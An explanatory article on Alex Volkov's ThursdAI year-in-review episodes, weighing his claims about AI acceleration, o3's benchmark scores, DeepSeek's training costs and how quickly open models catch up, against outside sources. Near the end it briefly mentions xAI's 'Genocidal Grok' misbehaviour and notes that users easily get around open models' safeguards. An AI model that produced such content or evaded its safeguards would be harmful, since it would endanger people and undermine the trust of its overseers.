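# Alex Volkov's ThursdAI year-in-review episodes and his picture of AI progress

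## Who is Alex Volkov, and what are his year-end reviews?

Alex Volkov hosts *ThursdAI*, a weekly live show about new AI models and products that is also released as a podcast and a newsletter. He works as "AI Evangelist" at Weights & Biases (W&B), which sells software to people who build AI systems and sponsors the show. Around the turn of most years, Volkov reviews the year's releases or guesses with his panel at what the next year will bring. He began these year-end reviews in 2023. They are informal and excitable, and they draw on his weekly coverage of the releases.

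*ThursdAI* started as a live show on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. On the show's third birthday, Volkov recalled that GPT-4 had been slow and expensive and "could barely code". The podcast feed starts on 14 July 2023 and had reached 181 episodes by mid-October 2026.

Volkov joined W&B after he had started the show, and seems to have done so only weeks before he made the first review. On an older profile page, he described himself as an AI consultant and the founder and chief executive of targum.video. His announcement of the W&B job appears on that page next to a thread for the 2 November show, apparently from 2023.

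CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, bought W&B in 2025 and still runs it under its old name. Riley (2026), in *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases*, covered one of the products CoreWeave has added to it. After the purchase, Volkov began writing about CoreWeave in *ThursdAI* as his own company. In the September 2025 notes he announced its purchase of a startup, OpenPipe, as news from "right here", and a month later he introduced OpenPipe's Kyle Corbitt as "my new colleague". By June 2026 he was writing "we launched" about a CoreWeave service. The podcast's standing description still called him W&B's AI Evangelist in October 2026. That description may be out of date, but he was signing on as "Alex here from W&B" as late as February 2026, so the title is probably still right.

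The sponsor matters most when Volkov covers openly released models that are too big for a home computer, because W&B and CoreWeave charge customers to run them. When the Chinese company Z.ai released one such model in February 2026, Volkov told readers that they could not run it at home and added "that's what W&B inference is for!" He is quite open about this, but he is an enthusiast for such models and his employer earns money when they are popular.

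### How the show works, and its vocabulary

Volkov hosts the show live each Thursday with a few regulars and guests who have news to present. It began on Twitter Spaces, Twitter's live audio rooms, and added video on Halloween 2024. The regulars listed in 2026 include Yam Peleg, Wolfram Ravenwolf, Nisten, a panelist who goes by LDJ, and Peter Gostev of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Guests are often the people who made the model under discussion, and Volkov likes to call them "friends of the pod."

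The panel tests new models as well as reading out announcements. In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro just as a show was starting. Nisten gave it the panel's usual test, a request for a game about driving on Mars. The first attempt would not display at all, and the second lacked the working physics that two rival models had managed a week earlier. LDJ noticed that Google's comparison table listed a competitor, Claude Opus 4.6, as "not supported" on a test of recall from very long texts, although Anthropic had reported 76% for it against Gemini's 26%. Someone at Google DeepMind replied that Anthropic had used an internal version for that figure. LDJ's catch was useful, but one prompt run twice is thin evidence about a model, and many of the panel's on-air conclusions rest on tests of that size.

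Volkov then publishes the recording, usually just over an hour and a half long, with a newsletter. The newsletter is also used as the episode's show notes in podcast apps, and it is the main written record of what he thought at the time.

They keep to much the same order every week. They start with a section headed "Open Source LLMs". An LLM, or large language model, is a program that has learned from a huge body of text and can answer questions and write prose and code. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open model, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. Volkov usually calls these models "open source", although many of their developers don't release the training data. The next section covers the big companies' models, most of which are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the owner's app or programming interface. The sponsor's segment, "This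 Week's Buzz", comes next and covers W&B's courses, workshops and products. It is followed by images, video and voice. A multimodal model handles some or all of those as well as text.

Much of the argument in every section is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. From late 2024 on, much of it is also about reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek's R1, which work through a long chain of steps before answering.

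"Agent" is harder to define. In January 2025, Volkov said on *ThursdAI* that the programmer Simon Willison asks everyone who announces an agent what they mean by the word, because the answers differ. Volkov's own working definition was a series of calls to a language model, running in a loop that corrects itself, with planning, outside tools and some sort of memory. He had first come across the idea in 2023 with AutoGPT, which reached 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub faster than any project before it but, he said, "did not work".

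Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an even vaguer term. Most people use it for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a person can, and Volkov acknowledged that nobody had defined it properly. In December 2024 he reported a definition from a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which AGI meant a system that generates $100 billion in profits. He wrote his notes quickly, and two weeks later he gave the same definition with "revenue" instead of "profits".

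### The reviews, and the one that is missing

Volkov has published three year-end reviews and promised a fourth.

| Date | Length | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 85 minutes | First anniversary of ChatGPT; the year's releases, month by month |
| 28 December 2023 | About 40 minutes | Predictions for 2024 from an open stage |
| End of 2024 | None published in the feed | Promised on 26 December 2024 as a recap with old and new predictions |
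| 25 December 2025 | 1 hour 49 minutes | The year's releases by quarter and month, as text, podcast and video |

Volkov made two year-end episodes in 2023, one looking back and the other looking ahead. He timed the first to the anniversary of ChatGPT's release, so it stops before December, when Google announced its first Gemini models and the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an important open model.

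On 26 December 2024 the live show ran to three hours, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a new model that morning. Volkov told readers that he would put out a bonus episode "in a few days", with a recap of the year, the panel's predictions from the year before and new ones for 2025. He had probably already recorded it during the live show, because the episode he published from that day lasts an hour and 35 minutes, well over an hour less than the broadcast.

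The bonus episode is not in the *ThursdAI* podcast feed. The next entry is an interview from 2 January 2025, and Volkov does not mention the recap in its notes. An ordinary show follows on 9 January. The feed had the same gap in July 2026. Volkov does not seem to have added the episode later under an old date either, because the number of episodes dated up to the end of 2024 did not change. It was 84 in mid-January 2025, when the feed held 86 episodes, two of them from that month. It was also 84 in May 2026, when the feed held 156, with 20 from 2026 and 52 from 2025.

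A web search turns up no trace of the recap. Volkov may have posted it as a video or only in the newsletter, but the podcast has no 2024 review.

This is a loss mostly because of the middle item on his list, going back over the predictions of December 2023. The panel would have graded its own forecasts while the year was still fresh. The nearest substitutes are the show notes of 26 December 2024 and 2 January 2025. The first are mainly about OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's V3, both less than a week old at the time. The second accompany an interview with João Moura, head of CrewAI, which makes software for building agents. Volkov looks ahead in both and occasionally looks back, but he doesn't review 2024 as a whole in either, so his view of that year has to come from passing remarks.

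Volkov's full-length review for 2025, *2025 a year of AI in review* (Volkov, 2025), opens with six large themes and then covers the year by quarter, listing each month's releases and pointing to the weekly episodes. Some podcast directories list it under a different title, about someone training a language model in space. He counted 51 episodes before this one, and the feed matches his count, apart from a set of conference interviews and a week off in late August. Because he built the review from those episodes, it is strong on launches, which the show covers, and probably weaker on anything that did not look like news in the week it happened.

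Volkov asked himself who needs such a review and whether most of it was already obsolete. He decided it would serve as a dated record, "a point in time check, we can get back to and feel the acceleration". He thought people get used to new AI tools so quickly that they forget how new the tools are. His examples were "vibe coding", a term then less than a year old for having a model write software from plain-language requests, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had come out early that year. This is a sensible reason to keep a record, but Volkov takes the acceleration for granted, so the review is better evidence of what came out and when than of whether the pace was rising.

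### Whose words they are

Volkov opened the 2025 notes by assuring readers that a real human was writing. A few paragraphs later, before the review itself, he added a postscript saying that the text below was "mostly authored by my co-author for this, Opus 4.5 high". He had picked Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, as the best at imitating his voice and tone over a long text. He also mentioned that he was on a break.

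The greeting and the reason for making the review are Volkov's own. A model drafted the six themes, the monthly lists and most of the verdicts, and he chose to publish them. He did not say how closely he had checked the draft, and at least one date is wrong. The January section lists DeepSeek's release of R1 under the 23rd, the Thursday when the show covered it, but the company released it on the 20th. A model working from many episode notes can be expected to make this kind of mistake.

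The model-written text is also more confident than Volkov was in January. Its line on 2025 as the year of agents is "We said it in January, and it came true". In his January notes, Volkov posed the idea as a question in the headline and by the end went only as far as "it looks like".

Even the quotations attributed to him are in the part he credited to the model. They presumably come from the year's shows, but it is safer to treat them as the model's selection until someone checks them against a recording. The audio of the review is a better guide to what he and the panel thought, although he also prepared for it with Opus's help.

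The older material is easier to attribute. Volkov credited no model at the top of the notes of 26 December 2024 or 2 January 2025, and the December notes twice misspell GPQA, a well-known science benchmark, as "GQPA", which looks like a person typing in a hurry. Both sets of notes can reasonably be treated as his own words. The two reviews of 2023 are recorded speech. Volkov hosted, but the stage was open to other speakers, so a prediction from 28 December 2023 should be attributed to whoever made it.

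His ordinary weekly notes from 2025 onward fall somewhere in between. In March 2026 Volkov complained that Claude Opus had given him four bullet points on a topic when he had asked for ten. He said he used it every week to summarise each topic and build the episode pages, in a format that had not changed for over a year. A month earlier he had let three AI tools edit an episode almost by themselves, and apologised to listeners for the rough cuts.

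## How fast did he think AI was improving?

Volkov thought AI was improving very fast in every year he covered, and by the end of 2025 he thought it was speeding up. He never settled on a way to measure the pace. In 2023 he showed the speed by picking a main event for each month. At the end of 2024 he compared one new model's test scores with those of earlier models. The scores are better evidence than the monthly events, although the version of the model that OpenAI eventually sold scored lower.

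### 2023, month by month

In the anniversary review of 30 November 2023, Volkov called March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, "the month of LLM superpowers". His main event for April was AutoGPT, an early attempt at an agent. For May he chose longer context windows, which let models take in more text at once.

He quoted GPT-4's scores of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 67% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored 70% and 48%. The launch dates, three and a half months apart, make this big jump look faster than it was, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

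AutoGPT did not work, so its fame is evidence of growing interest more than of growing ability. Context windows did grow, and Volkov still measures progress by them. When Anthropic made a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) standard for Claude Opus in March 2026, he recalled the excitement over 8,000 three years before. But in ThursdAI's *GPT 5.2 is HERE!* (2025), he wrote that long context is "easy to offer, hard to use well". OpenAI's own chart showed GPT-5.1's recall dropping sharply as the text got longer.

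The AI Daily Brief (2023), another newsletter, published a timeline for ChatGPT's anniversary that described GPT-4 as still the best language model. So for more than eight months of the year Volkov was reviewing, the state of the art barely advanced. Much of what he covered each week was probably other developers catching up with GPT-4 and programmers finding uses for it. Anyone reporting launches every Thursday would see so much of this that progress would seem fast.

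### The o3 announcement

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after the first preview of o1. Six days later Volkov wrote that he and most of his peers were "all shaken by how fast the jump in capabilities happened".

He gave most weight to o3's results on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Most people can do this, but language models had done badly at it for years until o3 scored 87.5%. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems that the research group Epoch AI compiled with professional mathematicians. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them, and o3 solved about 25%.

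Volkov also listed o3's scores of 96.7% on AIME, a math contest for strong American high-school students, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in open-source software, o3 scored 71.7%. The best score had been 4.4% a year earlier and 55% at the start of that month, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

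Some of his comparisons are better than others. On AIME, he compared o3 with GPT-4o, which scored 13.4%, but GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and o1 had already reached 83%. On GPQA, *o3, Oh My* (Zvi, 2024) puts o1 at 78%. Most of the jump on those two tests therefore came with o1. FrontierMath is his strongest example, because earlier models had solved almost none of its problems. The weakest is an IQ of 157, a figure Volkov repeated from someone who had calculated it from o3's rating in programming contests, which doesn't measure IQ.

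His ARC-AGI figure, 87.5%, was also from the expensive setting. The newsletter Transformer gave both that score and the 75.7% from the cheaper setting. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, later estimated that the 87.5% run had cost about $4,500 per puzzle.

### Why he expected more: the "flywheel"

Volkov expected more jumps like this one because of what he thought had caused it. Until 2024, developers had improved language models mainly by training bigger ones on more text. The gains followed fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws. In November 2024, when the press was reporting that those gains had slowed, Volkov put "No Walls" in an episode title.

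Volkov saw reasoning models as a second route to improvement. A developer can let a trained model work longer on each question, trying an approach, checking it and starting again if it fails. This uses more computing time when the model answers, or "test-time compute", which Volkov called "our additional new scaling law". Ball's *Joy and Curiosity 20* quotes ARC Prize's guess that o3 searches through possible chains of thought for one that solves the task.

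He also thought the first route still worked. OpenAI had a bigger base model on the way, later released as GPT-4.5, and he expected it to improve any reasoning model built on it.

The last step joins the two routes, because a developer can train the next model on the long worked solutions that a reasoning model writes. "Flywheel is upon us," Volkov wrote, "models get better and make better models." His evidence was DeepSeek's V3, which had come out that morning. DeepSeek had used its reasoning model R1 to help train V3, and he thought this had probably made V3 better at maths and code.

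Two weeks later he found support for the second route in rStar-Math, a Microsoft project. It used small models, one with only 3.8 billion parameters, which explored many possible next steps in a solution and followed the promising ones. The models got about 90% on a test of competition maths, a striking result for their size. Volkov announced that they had beaten o1, but the figures he gave were for o1-preview (85.5%), which they had beaten, and the smaller o1-mini (90%), which they had tied.

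Test-time compute has held up well as an explanation. A year later Willison (2025), in *2025*, called reasoning a signature feature of models from nearly every other major lab. But Volkov left out the training that teaches a model to use extra thinking time, without which that time is of little use. Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training in 2025. A model attempts maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model thereby learns to break a problem into parts and work through them. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, also treated this kind of training as central.

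There was less evidence for the flywheel itself. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's solutions does improve it, sometimes by a lot. According to the 2025 review, a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on maths benchmarks. But this kind of training brings a model closer to the one it learns from, and the flywheel requires it to surpass that model. One way to achieve this is to use problems with checkable answers, so that a developer can train only on correct solutions.

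Volkov had a better example in March 2026. Karpathy had left an agent running overnight to speed up the training of a small language model. It ran 83 experiments and found about 20 improvements, which together cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.8. "This is how the singularity starts", Volkov told his readers. The agent did improve the way people train AI systems, and it did so on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. But an 11% saving on one small model is far from a loop in which each generation of AI builds a much better one.

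### Was it AGI?

Volkov raised the question of whether o3 was AGI but didn't answer it. He remarked that the goalposts for AGI "move all the time", and reported that some people thought software engineers were "cooked". He then discussed the profit test for AGI in the leaked Microsoft agreement, which o3 obviously did not meet.

He was less careful in January 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Volkov summarized this as "AGI? Done," though Altman had not claimed to have built it. In March 2026, Volkov instead put both sides of a disagreement in an episode title. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had said that AGI was here, while AI models were scoring under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzle test.

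### What o3 scored once people could use it

When Volkov wrote his December notes, only safety testers had access to o3. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and it did worse than the company had suggested in its announcement.

| Benchmark | o3 as announced, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on computing used | 41% or 53%, depending on reasoning setting | 90.5% |
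| FrontierMath | About 25% | About 10% | About 40%, leaving out the hardest tier |
| AIME | 96.7% (2024 papers) | 91.6% (2024 papers) | 100% (2025 papers) |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% | Over 90% |

ARC Prize and Epoch AI ran the April tests on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath themselves. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December one and used less computing power. Unlike the released model, the December model had also trained on some of the public ARC-AGI puzzles. Epoch AI used a newer and larger set of problems than OpenAI had, and thought OpenAI might have allowed its model more computing time. The drop was small on AIME and GPQA, where OpenAI reported both sets of figures.

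Volkov was describing what OpenAI could do with a very large budget per question, but he wrote as if everyone would have it in a few weeks. That took about a year. GPT-5.2 passed o3's announced ARC-AGI score in December 2025, and ARC Prize put the cost at under $12 per puzzle, down from $4,500 twelve months earlier. That drop is better evidence of rapid progress than anything in his notes on o3.

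Since then the older tests have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. Volkov titled an episode in February 2026 "every benchmark collapsed", and by that spring his headlines were about open problems in mathematics. GPT-5.4 solved one that had been open for 20 years, and in May he announced that AI had solved another that was 80 years old.

### Did progress speed up?

In the 2025 review, Volkov took it for granted that AI progress was accelerating. That would mean models gained more in the later period than in an earlier one of the same length, a comparison he rarely made. In December 2025, for example, he reported that GPT-5.2 had scored about 70% on GDPval, a test of office work such as slides and spreadsheets. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 47% when OpenAI launched the test in September. "Talk about acceleration!" he wrote, but it takes at least three scores to show that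 improvement is speeding up.

Independent measures nevertheless support his view. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can still track progress after the easier benchmarks become too easy. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models had gained about 8 points a year until roughly April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months recently.

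On both measures, the change came around 2024. That timing fits the long stretch at GPT-4's level in 2023 and Volkov's feeling at the end of 2024 that something had shifted. Epoch AI's estimate describes a single increase to a faster, fairly steady rate rather than a pace that keeps rising.

All of these measures have a further limit, because most of the tests have answers that a program can check, and developers now train models on that kind of task. *December Wrap Up* (2025), a newsletter, described a growing gap between these abilities and others, with coding agents as its example of rapid gains. Programmers did notice a change outside the benchmarks. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, singled out November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, as an important point for AI-assisted programming. Volkov and his panel mostly write software and use these tools every day, so they would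 have seen AI progress where it was fastest.

### The "perfect" olympiad scores

The 2025 review's line about reasoning models that "score perfect on math olympiads", from the part that Opus drafted, is wrong as written. *AI breakthroughs spur race for superintelligence* (2025) reported that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That was enough for a gold medal, but neither system solved the hardest of the six problems. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale also scored 35 out of 42, a figure ThursdAI had given three weeks before the review.

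The perfect score was probably GPT-5.2's 100% on AIME, a qualifying round for the US olympiad. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Willison quoted, pointed out that an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, while an olympiad answer is a multi-page proof that takes experts hours to grade. His colleague Alexander Wei estimated, in a post reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), that a top human needs about 10 minutes for an AIME problem and 100 minutes for an olympiad problem.

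Even the gold medals were weaker evidence of rapid progress than the excitement suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that models could already solve easy and medium problems at this level. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a fairly hard problem from the US olympiad. That year's IMO exam had no problems of difficulty between those and the "brutal" last one, so a system somewhat better than its predecessors would have got the same score.

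### Safety, misuse and regulation

The main events Volkov chose for March, April and May 2023 were all about what models could do. The AI Daily Brief's anniversary timeline, by contrast, included that May's Senate hearing on AI, where Altman testified. The notes to ThursdAI's predictions episode, *a BUNCH of new multimodal OSS, OpenAI getting sued by NYT* (2023), do mention law, because the *New York Times* had just sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

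A year later Volkov discussed o3's scores, its price and whether it was AGI. *AI #96*, a newsletter covering the same week, also mentioned that o3 would soon enter full safety testing and that OpenAI had a new method for aligning its models. In his notes, Volkov mentioned misuse in connection with a voice model from the company Hume that could imitate a person from five seconds of speech. When he asked Hume's chief executive about releasing it openly, the executive didn't seem to think that was safe. The interview of 2 January 2025 has a segment of about six minutes called "Addressing Concerns About AI".

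None of the six themes in the 2025 review is about safety, misuse or regulation, and neither is any item listed under January. The only government policy mentioned is the chip restrictions that Chinese labs had overcome. The weekly show had covered more of these topics. Volkov named the White House's AI Action Plan in the title of a July episode, and the title of a May episode included "Genocidal Grok", a reference to the misbehaviour of xAI's chatbot.

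## Did open models catch up as he said?

Open models did catch up with older closed models, usually within months and at much lower prices. They have seldom matched the best closed model available at the time, although Volkov has claimed in episode titles more than once that they had. He recognized early how good the Chinese open models were, and most of his mistakes about them are in headlines and individual numbers.

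### From LLaMA to Mixtral

In his November 2023 anniversary review, Volkov started the story of open models in February, when Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models. He gave its score on the MMLU exam as 30%, which is too low for any of the four. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported 35.1% for the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, and 63.4% for the largest, with 65 billion. The largest version was within seven points of GPT-3.5, while Volkov's figure would put LLaMA only slightly above the 25% or so expected from guessing.

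LLaMA could continue text but had little training in following instructions. In March, Stanford researchers fixed this cheaply by training the smallest version on answers from an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca. Another group trained Vicuna on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Meta followed with LLaMA 2 in July, and Mistral released Mixtral in December. In his notes of 28 December, Volkov asked whether the holidays were the time to "catch up to the big companies".

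Catching up took much longer than the holidays. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared the models of that period on four benchmarks, scaling each so that the best result counted as 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and the largest LLaMA 2 averaged 39.9. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on this measure until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a bigger Mixtral from April 2024 scored 121, while the first GPT-4, released 13 months earlier, scored 126.

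Open models caught up at the end of 2024 partly because the top models had stopped extending their lead. Cloutier and colleagues noted that OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4. On their measure, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

### Was DeepSeek V3 as good as Claude?

Volkov described V3 as "beating Claude" in the title of one episode, but in his summary of the same episode he called it an "Open Source Claude level model at $6M". His fairest description came further down in the notes, where he wrote that it was "not all the way beating Claude yet".

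V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, 256 small networks, called experts, replace the one large network of a conventional model. For each token, the model scores all 256 and runs only the top eight, plus one shared expert that always runs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which makes it far cheaper to train and run than a conventional model of the same size. But all the parameters still have to fit in memory, and Volkov reckoned he would need eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips to run it.

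The design works badly if a few experts get most of the tokens, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a gentler method, slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones after each training step. These adjustments changed which experts ran but not how much weight their outputs got.

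DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 that transfers data between chips more slowly. Volkov got the token and chip counts about right, but he said the model had 658 billion parameters. The download page listed 685 billion, a total that includes an add-on module, so he probably swapped two digits.

DeepSeek compared V3 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 tests, and V3 scored higher on 16 of them. Some of the results were:

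| Test | DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 39.2% | 16.0% |
| MATH-500 (contest maths) | 90.2% | 78.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among competitors) | 51.6 | 20.3 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 42.0% | 50.8% |
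| SimpleQA (short factual questions in English) | 24.9% | 28.4% |

V3's biggest leads were on contest problems. It trailed Claude by almost nine points on SWE-bench Verified, the test in the table closest to a programmer's ordinary work, so a programmer could reasonably have preferred Claude.

Volkov also called V3 "frontier level", which is true only if reasoning models are excluded, as they were in DeepSeek's comparison. According to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, OpenAI's o1 scored 61.7% on a public leaderboard for Aider Polyglot, while V3 scored 48.5%. The full o1 came out three weeks before V3.

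### What the $6 million paid for

The "$6M" in Volkov's headline is a calculation from chip time. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context window | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training on instructions and feedback | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
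| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total leaves out earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. The total is also an estimate based on rental prices, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on its chips or staff. The 5,000 hours also seem too few to cover developing R1, whose solutions DeepSeek used in the final stage.

The omitted experiments probably cost more than the final run. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho observed that AI companies, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, use most of their computing power for experiments. So the figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final run, but a poor guide to what a company would need to spend to invent the model.

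Volkov mentioned the chips and the training data, but not the exclusions. His claim that V3 was "15x cheaper" than Llama 3.1 405B was also somewhat high, because the saving in training computation was closer to tenfold. A tenfold saving was still a big achievement, and it is a better comparison than the dollar figure because it covers only the final training run of each model.

### R1 and the Chinese lead in 2025

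DeepSeek released R1, built on the base version of V3, on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company first collected a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's problem-solving. Next it trained the model on a filtered set of generated answers and on material for writing and other tasks. A second round of reinforcement learning aimed to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

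In the 2025 review, Volkov put R1's training cost at "allegedly only $5.5M". That is almost certainly the figure for V3, which doesn't include the extra training stages for R1. At the end of the year, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, still considered R1's exact cost unclear.

The part of the review that Claude drafted also says that R1 matched o1 at one-fiftieth of the price. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, puts the price difference at 30 times. On a wider set of reasoning tests, Cloutier and colleagues found R1 about 12 points behind o1. DeepSeek's May 2025 update closed that gap, eight and a half months after the first o1 preview. Cloutier and colleagues also wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. That is hard to believe, since its app reached the top of Apple's download chart.

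The review's larger claim, that Chinese labs "dominated" open releases in 2025, is right. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* reached the same conclusion and added that nearly every notable Chinese model of the year was open. Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example. Baidu, previously committed to closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5, while Meta was moving away from open releases.

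Scores on Epoch AI's index are consistent with Volkov's account. DeepSeek's V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's best open Qwen3 model all scored about 146, while OpenAI's largest open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 141.

None of this put China ahead in AI as a whole. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 scored 154 on the same index that December. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that Chinese models had caught up with or even passed their rivals elsewhere in capability and adoption, which is plausible for open models but too strong for all models.

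### How many months behind?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it put the lag at four months, or eight points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When they required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. They thought even six months might be too short, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. Closed labs also don't always release their strongest models.

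Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the test. Volkov titled an episode "GLM 5.2 total victory: the week open source won and nobody panicked", but the victory was over other open models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests them. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

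He had also overstated open models' progress in February, with the title "Open source just pulled up to Opus 4.6". GLM-5, one of the open models released that week, scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, against 155 for Claude Opus 4.6. It matched the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025, eight months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the best case for an open model matching the current leaders. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledged that K3 might score above Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work because Anthropic had built better tools around its model and because any developer can train a model on tasks that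 closely resemble a public benchmark.

Cloutier and colleagues also found that the time open models needed to catch up had roughly halved with each era of AI. It took eight and a half months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, which they treated as that era's first model. This and Epoch AI's finding that the lag grew slightly can both be true, because Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open models took to reach the first closed model of each era. OpenAI and Anthropic were by then releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so an open lab could catch that first model quickly and still be several releases behind. Three eras are also very few from which to project a trend.

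In late 2026 the best open models are still Chinese and some months behind. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about seven months in September, on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in October, on cybersecurity.

### Cheaper, and good enough

Many users care more about whether an open model can match last year's best closed model for less money. By that measure, Volkov's enthusiasm holds up well. Cloutier and colleagues, who had dismissed R1, thought that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. By August 2026 Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March.

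Headline prices such as Volkov's "1/20th the price" may overstate the saving on a whole task, because companies charge by the token and models differ in how many tokens they use. After DeepSeek trained an older model on R1's solutions, that model's answers to maths problems became about twice as long.

Cheap access to last year's abilities also creates a security risk that Volkov's headlines leave out, because attackers can do damage without the best model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed leaders in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covered the same analysis and noted that users can easily get around an open model's safeguards, since nobody controls access to it. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed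 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

### How much came from copying American models?

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. Training on another model's answers, usually called distillation, goes back to Alpaca and Vicuna, whose developers were open about it. People disagree about how much of Chinese labs' recent progress it explains.

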